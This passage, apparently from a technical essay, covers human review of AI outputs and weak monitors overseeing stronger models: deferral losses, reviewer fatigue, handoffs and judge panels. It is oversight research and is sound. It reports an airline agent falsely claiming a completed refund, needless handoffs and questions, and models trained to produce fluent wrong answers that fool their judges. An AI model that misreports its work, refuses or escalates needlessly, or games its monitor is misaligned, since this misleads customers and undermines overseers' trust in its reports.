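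Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions, a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If *g* is the probability that the classifier answers, the loss to minimise on each case is:

$$\text{loss} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{model wrong}] + (1-g)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{person wrong}]$$

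Here **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Computing this loss requires records of the person's decisions on cases with known answers. Many operators don't have these records, and none exist for a new reviewer.

The person's accuracy also changes during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their method therefore accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. One of their example reviewers starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines towards 50%. If the model is right on 75% of a certain kind of case, the system should hand those cases to the reviewer at first and keep them once the reviewer's accuracy falls below 75%. The method beat earlier ones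 that assume constant accuracy, but only with simulated reviewers who followed fatigue curves of this shape.

### Three hundred reviews for 10,000 cases

Review capacity often decides the threshold before any calculation of costs does. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, its reviewers can check 300, and a calibrated monitor sorts the cases as follows:

| Chance of error | Cases per day | Errors among them |
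|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 170 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 |

With the figures used earlier for a human check ($2 per review, 90% of errors corrected, $50 per uncorrected error), any case with a chance of error above 4.4% is worth reviewing. Each day, 2,000 cases exceed that threshold. If reviewers can check only 300, the threshold has to rise to between 10% and 30%. The reviewers then see 120 errors, and 330 go out unchecked. Even with a perfect monitor, 150 of the 450 errors would go out unchecked, because reviewers can check only 300 cases.

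Keeping the lower threshold would be worse. The monitor would flag 2,000 cases, and if reviewers took the first 300 to arrive, they would see only about 44 errors. When there are more flagged cases than reviewers can check, they should review those with the highest scores first.

The next case in line has a 10% chance of error, so reviewing it would save $4.50 on average and cost $2. Adding reviewers would save more than it cost until they covered all 2,000 cases, and the cap costs the operator a net $4,250 a day. Random audits also use up some of the 300 reviews. Using 30 reviews for audits would find about one error a day, while using them on high-scoring cases would find nine. But the audits would let the operator estimate how many errors go out unchecked.

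The threshold should rise further when reviewers are busy. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the best policy hands a case to a reviewer only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting. Suppose each waiting case costs $0.10 a minute and the reviewers finish one case every two minutes. A case that joins an empty queue adds $0.20 in waiting costs, while one that joins 50 others waits about 102 minutes and adds about $10. If an error costs $50 and a $2 review always finds it, the threshold rises from about a 4% chance of error to about 24%, even before counting the delay to later cases.

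Agents can reduce the demand on a person by looking for missing information themselves, though each failed search makes the next one less promising. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use the example of an agent that handles a purchase and lacks a specification. If *p* is the probability that the specification is in the company's records, and each search finds it with probability *α* when it is there, the chance of success after *k* failures is:

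$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, successive searches have success probabilities of 30%, 21%, 14% and 8%. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer and withdraw the question if a later search succeeds.

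When several agents share one person, scoring each question separately does not give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. One policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The policy assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and that the person's answers are always right.

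### What to include in a handoff

A reviewer who receives only a transcript and a score has to reconstruct the case before deciding. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, lists what one participant should pass to the next: a summary of the task, its status, the next action, anything that blocks progress, and the policies that apply. An agent that declines to continue must also categorize its reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit to its authority.

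For the airline case that Advani describes, where the agent claimed a refund that the database did not contain, a useful handoff could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Change the reservation and refund $686 |
| Current state | Reservation unchanged, no refund recorded |
| Already done | The agent told the customer that both were complete |
| Reason for the flag | The closing message conflicts with the database |
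| Decision needed | Does policy allow the refund, and who corrects the message to the customer? |

Software should fill in the current state from the database and the log of tool calls, because an agent writing that line could repeat the false claim that caused the handoff. The line on what the agent has already done matters most when those actions have effects outside the system, because a reviewer who does not know that a payment went through may send it again.

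In some cases, the agent needs only an answer from a person and can keep the task. In one of CHAP's examples, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent sends a person a short question with fixed options, and a default applies if nobody answers in time. The default has to be safe because it may apply often when reviewers are busy.

### Handoffs in customer service

The largest field test of such handoffs took place on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled the standardised ones. A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to the supervisor when the request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer became frustrated. Supervisors could also step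 in unprompted.

The agent started 11,069 chats, and a person finished 65% of them. The table compares each group with similar chats that workers in the other group handled from the start.

| Route to a person | Share of chats | Duration | Customer returned within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithm: request too hard | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
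| Algorithm: customer frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% and −64.6% where the table has 50% and −48%.)

Handoffs for technical reasons preserved quality but took some extra time. Handoffs of frustrated customers went badly and typically came late in the chat. Workers also put less effort into these chats. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases, and showed less initiative in looking for information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as beyond repair. An earlier trigger might help, but it would also produce more false alarms, whose effects the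 comparison does not include.

The trial randomised workers but not customers' moods. The comparison chats match on the issue, the customer and the worker, but many customers in them never became angry, so some of the difference probably reflects people who would have been unhappy whoever handled their chat. The randomised comparison covers all the standardised chats. These became about 15% shorter, their ratings fell by 0.41 points, and the share of customers who came back did not clearly change. Ratings on the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often.

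### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans but approve permission requests without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

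In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful with their own code than they were in the test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the automatic alternative to human review the default. The study does not show how much of the decline came from tiredness and how much from trust in the agent.

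Figures this low would greatly change the staffing calculation. If reviewers corrected 17% of the errors they saw instead of 90%, a $2 review of a possible $50 error would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 24%. If they corrected 5%, the chance would have to be above 80%. Permission prompts are a different task from reviewing flagged answers, so an operator should measure the correction rate directly, for instance by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many reviewers catch at different times of day.

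### Needless handoffs and questions

An agent can also hand over a case it could have closed. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a simulated airline customer demands compensation for a past flight. The agent checks the reservation, finds that policy forbids a refund and explains this. The customer asks "Are you calling me a liar?" and demands a supervisor, and the agent transfers the call. *XYEval* treats this as a failure because the agent already knew the answer. A company might still want to honour a request for a human, but it should count such transfers separately from those where the agent lacked knowledge or authority.

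Coding agents often hand control back to the user, for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stops. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, in 13% the request was vague, and in 12% it lacked credentials or access. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary, but the study does not measure how many. An agent with the right access could probably get some of the test results itself.

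Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures needless questions using tasks with known gaps that only a person can fill. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern one of the gaps, so low precision means that the agent asks needless questions. Recall is the share of the gaps that the questions resolve, and it is low when the agent guesses instead of asking. If a task has three gaps and two of the agent's six questions each resolve a different one, the agent's precision is 33% and its recall is 67%.

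Operators of a live system don't have a list of the gaps, but they can still count handoffs by stated reason. CHAP recommends tracking how often agents decline to continue, because a high rate may point to missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. If most handoffs concern missing credentials, granting access will reduce reviewers' workload more than a better threshold would.

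## When the monitor is weaker than the model it watches

A monitor that is weaker than the model it watches can still be useful when checking an output is easier than producing it, or when the monitor has evidence or training that the larger model lacks. Both advantages can shrink as the larger model improves, because it makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot.

### Checking and producing

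Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a solution only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Some agent work is similar. An agent may need hours to repair a program, while a small model can easily read "48 passed, 0 failed" at the end of the test log.

Access to the right evidence can make up for a lack of capability. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares ways of assessing customer-service agents on 120 human-labelled runs. A check at the point where the agent commits its changes did better than a small language model judge on two criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, was not significantly better than that check, and it became too strict when the researchers gave it the policy document. Training can also make up for a monitor's small size. Advani's word-frequency detector, trained on labelled runs, beat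 far larger judges that had received no examples.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can score right answers above wrong ones without being able to produce right answers efficiently, which supports the view that checking and producing are separate skills. The proof does not show that training will result in such a model for a particular task.

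Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how the advantage of checking varies between tasks. They used 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks and calculated the gain from each pairing:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the monitor accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 72 accepted answers, 87.5% are right, 17.5 points above the model's original 70%. An operator could expect roughly this improvement from having the model retry until the monitor accepts an answer.

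Gains were largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and smaller for common-sense questions, science questions and exam questions that depend on specialised knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it. A small model that has never learned which mutation sotorasib targets cannot tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one, so a search tool would help it more than a longer prompt.

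Mathematical proofs are also hard to check, although mathematics is otherwise one of the easier subjects to check. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that after one false step, the rest of a proof can be locally valid and still fail to prove anything. Checking the final answer is little help because it can be right even when the argument has gaps, according to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether monitors can find faulty steps in frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, and it counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong.

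Small models check proofs better than one might expect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models with two frontier models on human-graded, competition-level proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes another approach, rewriting a proof as separate modules and checking them one at a time, so that each check covers less text.

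### How accuracy depends on both models

The most detailed study of weak and strong monitors is *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each check solutions from all 15 models, including itself. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The monitors had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

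Monitors generally caught far fewer errors when the model they watched was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems on which every model made at least one mistake, so the drop is not simply due to strong models failing on different problems. Some of it may come from errors that the two Qwen models share, but nearly all the other monitors showed the same trend.

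Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' solutions. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A monitor that looks for contradictions will find few in such solutions.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms, and the detection rate showed no clear trend. Monitors often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected right answers when their own solutions were wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms the researchers examined involved such a mistake.

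A more capable monitor helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose almost linearly with the monitor's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The cheaper Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o on very easy and very hard problems, and when the monitored model was strong, but in these cases neither monitor raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 points.

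Monitoring worked better when a strong model checked a weaker one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. This supports using a cascade where the task allows it.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared two versions of an answer, one improved with a user's feedback and one improved without it. It preferred the version with feedback, which the study treats as the correct choice, in 80.8% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the answers, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had written them. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the stronger of the two Gemini models, so even a monitor with a moderate advantage can struggle. Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 67.6%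 of cases when it judged its own answers.

### Errors that both models make

A monitor is likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

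Suppose a monitor answers each four-option question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. The larger model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the monitor gets 40 of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 40, the monitor misses 24 errors and flags 26. If their wrong choices were random, it would miss about 13 and flag about 37. If the monitor is right on 80% of all questions, it also gets 160 questions wrong that the larger model gets right, and it flags those correct answers too. In the 60% case, only 26 of its 186 flags, or 14%, then mark real errors.

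Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted errors that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A weak monitor that makes this second mistake will raise many false alarms.

Agreement between models also has to be adjusted for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply by being right. A standard measure does this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models:

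$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If the actual total is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use each model's probabilities.

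The researchers then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained part of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be right and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

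Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even between models from different companies. They also found that models of similar size share more errors, so a much smaller monitor may repeat slightly fewer of the large model's mistakes, although it knows less overall.

Choosing a monitor from another model family reduces the problem. Lu and colleagues found that monitors accepted more wrong answers when the solutions they were checking resembled their own, and that pairing models from different families produced the largest gains. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for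 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Combining several weak monitors

If monitors made independent mistakes, a majority vote among many weak ones would be highly accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each example. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the number of judges *k* and the average correlation between their errors, *φ*:

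$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of examples and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

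People also disagreed about many of these examples, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel of ten judges had about 3.5 effective votes. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed.

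Running several checks in sequence has the same weakness. If each check lets through 20% of wrong answers, three independent checks let through 0.8%, but three checks that are all fooled by the same wrong answers still let through 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses these shared blind spots and concludes that developers have to test a monitor on the monitored model's own errors. A monitor can do well on planted mistakes and still miss the ones that the model tends to make.

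Weaver, a system for combining weak monitors, had much better results. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question. Weaver then used 33 monitors, each with up to 72 billion parameters, to choose one. Some were prompted judges and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions.

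| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Always choose a right answer if there is one | 91.9% |

Weaver gives each monitor a weight that reflects its estimated accuracy. Suppose monitor A accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A rejects an answer that B and C accept. A majority vote would accept it. But A's rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.10 / 0.80, and each acceptance multiplies them by only 0.60 / 0.50:

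$$0.125 \times 1.2 \times 1.2 = 0.18$$

If right and wrong answers were equally common beforehand, the answer now has about a 15% chance of being right.

Weaver needs very few labelled answers because it estimates the monitors' accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another. It gets the overall share of right answers from labels for about 1% of the questions. The calculation assumes that the monitors' errors are independent given whether the answer is right, which Kohli's results make doubtful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each additional monitor helped less than the last, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

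The difference between the two studies probably comes from how much the monitors varied in quality. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so weighting could gain little, and established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weaver's monitors varied far more, so identifying the poor ones helped. Weaver's task was also easier than accepting or rejecting a single answer, because it only had to rank 100 answers to the same question.

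Running 33 monitors takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same datasets, so its accuracy on a new kind of task is unknown. The result does show that a very small monitor can learn from stronger ones when the task stays the same.

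### Override or escalate?

A weak monitor can be good enough to raise doubts about an answer without being good enough to replace it with its own. Suppose a model produces 950 right outputs and 50 wrong ones. A monitor that flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones would flag 130 in total, of which 35 are wrong and 95 are right.

If the system replaces every flagged output with the monitor's own answer, it may repair 40% of the wrong ones and spoil 20% of the right ones. That repairs 14 outputs and spoils 19, so accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.5%. If the system instead sends the 130 flagged outputs to a stronger check that repairs 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, it repairs 28 and spoils about 2, so accuracy rises to 97.6%.

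The minimum precision follows from the same formula as in Theron's experiment with inserted doubt. It is 0.20 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 33%, for overriding the model with the monitor's own answers, and 0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02), or about 2.4%, for escalating to the stronger check. Only 27% of the flags are real, so they can justify escalation but not an override.

Now suppose the developer upgrades the monitored model. The new version gets 99% of outputs right, but its remaining errors are subtler, so the monitor detects only half of them.

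| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right outputs without intervention | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 35 of 50 | 5 of 10 |
| Right outputs flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are real | 27% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy if the monitor's answer replaces flagged outputs | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy if the system escalates flagged outputs | 97.6% | 99.2% |

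Overriding now spoils about 20 right answers to repair two wrong ones. Escalation still helps, but the system now needs more than 50 escalations to gain one right answer, up from five before the upgrade. The repair rates may also be too optimistic for the new model. If the new model is already the strongest available, the system can escalate only to tests, other tools or a person.

An operator who sees the total number of flags fall from 130 to 104 could easily miss this change and conclude that the model had improved modestly while the monitor worked as before.

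### Wrong answers that convince the monitor

A capable model can make a wrong answer persuasive without intending to mislead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this with nine question-answering tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In one setup, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose an answer and argued for it to a judge, usually a weaker model, that could ask it questions. The judge was equally convinced whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. When a second copy of the model argued for the other answer, the judge accepted wrong answers less often. But when the judge had all the relevant information from the start, the debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone.

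Training can make the problem much worse. If a developer rewards a model for outputs that a monitor accepts, the model may learn to produce outputs that the monitor accepts by mistake. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems this way. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model with three judges, before training and after 150 steps.

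| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

After the model was trained with the weakest judge, that judge accepted almost all of its answers, but most were wrong. Accuracy stayed at 32% when training rewarded correct answers instead, so the collapse in accuracy came from the judge.

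The wrong answers were usually fluent. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger of the two trained models correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this answer, although a calculator would have caught the error.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw the same process in larger models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge's approval kept rising after the model's accuracy began to fall. When they weakened the judge further, accuracy began to fall sooner.

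The studies differ on the cause. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the capability gap between judge and model, while Wang's results fit better with the judge's own quality being decisive. Weakening the judge changes both, so it cannot show which one matters. Wang tested 12 pairings, only one of which had a judge smaller than the model, and could not separate the two explanations statistically. In either case, an operator who uses a monitor's verdicts as a training reward should not expect its error rates to stay the same. Those rates would be even less reliable if the monitored model deliberately evaded detection.

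A critic can help the judge resist persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to write short criticisms of its own solutions, which the judge read before deciding. The judge then kept telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without criticism and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because the judge favoured longer text. Without a limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time.

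Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics without any training. In each of five pairs of models, a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming or logic problems. In the pair with the largest gap in ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. Adding a critic as strong as the answering model raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points in three pairs with the main prompt. It had no measurable effect in the other two.

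Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so an operator could try a single critique. But a critic stronger than the monitor costs more to run, so it makes more sense for flagged cases than for every output.

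### Keeping a monitor useful after an upgrade

Upgrading the watched model can change how often it is wrong, what kinds of errors it makes and how it writes. How this affects a trained monitor depends on the signals the monitor uses. Advani's false-success detector, for example, transferred well to new model families but poorly to a new domain. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests monitors that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic. A monitor trained to return only a score fell from an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar material to between 0.51 and 0.58 on six other datasets. The best monitor that used a language model's text-generating ability fell from 0.96 to 0.64 on one dataset but stayed above 0.82 on the other five.

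Retraining helps only if the new labels come from somewhere other than the monitor. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image generator that changed over five rounds of training. When the monitor was kept fixed, its scores agreed less and less with those of an external panel. The researchers also tried retraining the monitor after each round on new images that it had labelled itself, so it learned from its own mistakes as if they were correct. Agreement recovered briefly and then fell again, and the peak correlation dropped from 0.50 in the best round to 0.19 in the last.

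The new labels should therefore come from tests, people or another independent source, and cover the upgraded model's outputs. Random audits can provide them, but if the model rarely fails, finding enough errors takes many reviews. Replaying requests that the old model got wrong is an easier way to start, but it gives no estimate of the overall error rate.

A weak monitor can still detect that a model has changed, even if it misjudges some outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a monitor's biases cancel when it assesses two versions of a model in the same way. For example, a monitor that is too strict about short answers will be equally strict with both versions. But it will miss changes in behavior that it can't assess, and its biases may not cancel if the new version writes much shorter answers than the old one.

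Comparing answers may also be easier than scoring them one at a time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from the previous half-year to judge 16 newer ones. Comparing pairs of answers predicted the newer models' performance better than giving each answer an absolute score, and the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of method. A system that normally produces one answer would have to generate a second, so comparison is better suited to testing an upgrade than to monitoring every request.

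Tools are the most direct way to give a weak monitor a lasting advantage. A database query is just as reliable when the agent becomes more persuasive, and a test suite gives the same result whoever wrote the code. For mathematics, Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention Lean, a language for writing formal proofs that a computer can check. The checker can be far less capable than the model that found the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, or that the test suite covers the user's request.

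*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends using language model judges only for criteria that software cannot compute. In one of its tests, a judge's verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. In another, the judges cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they assessed.
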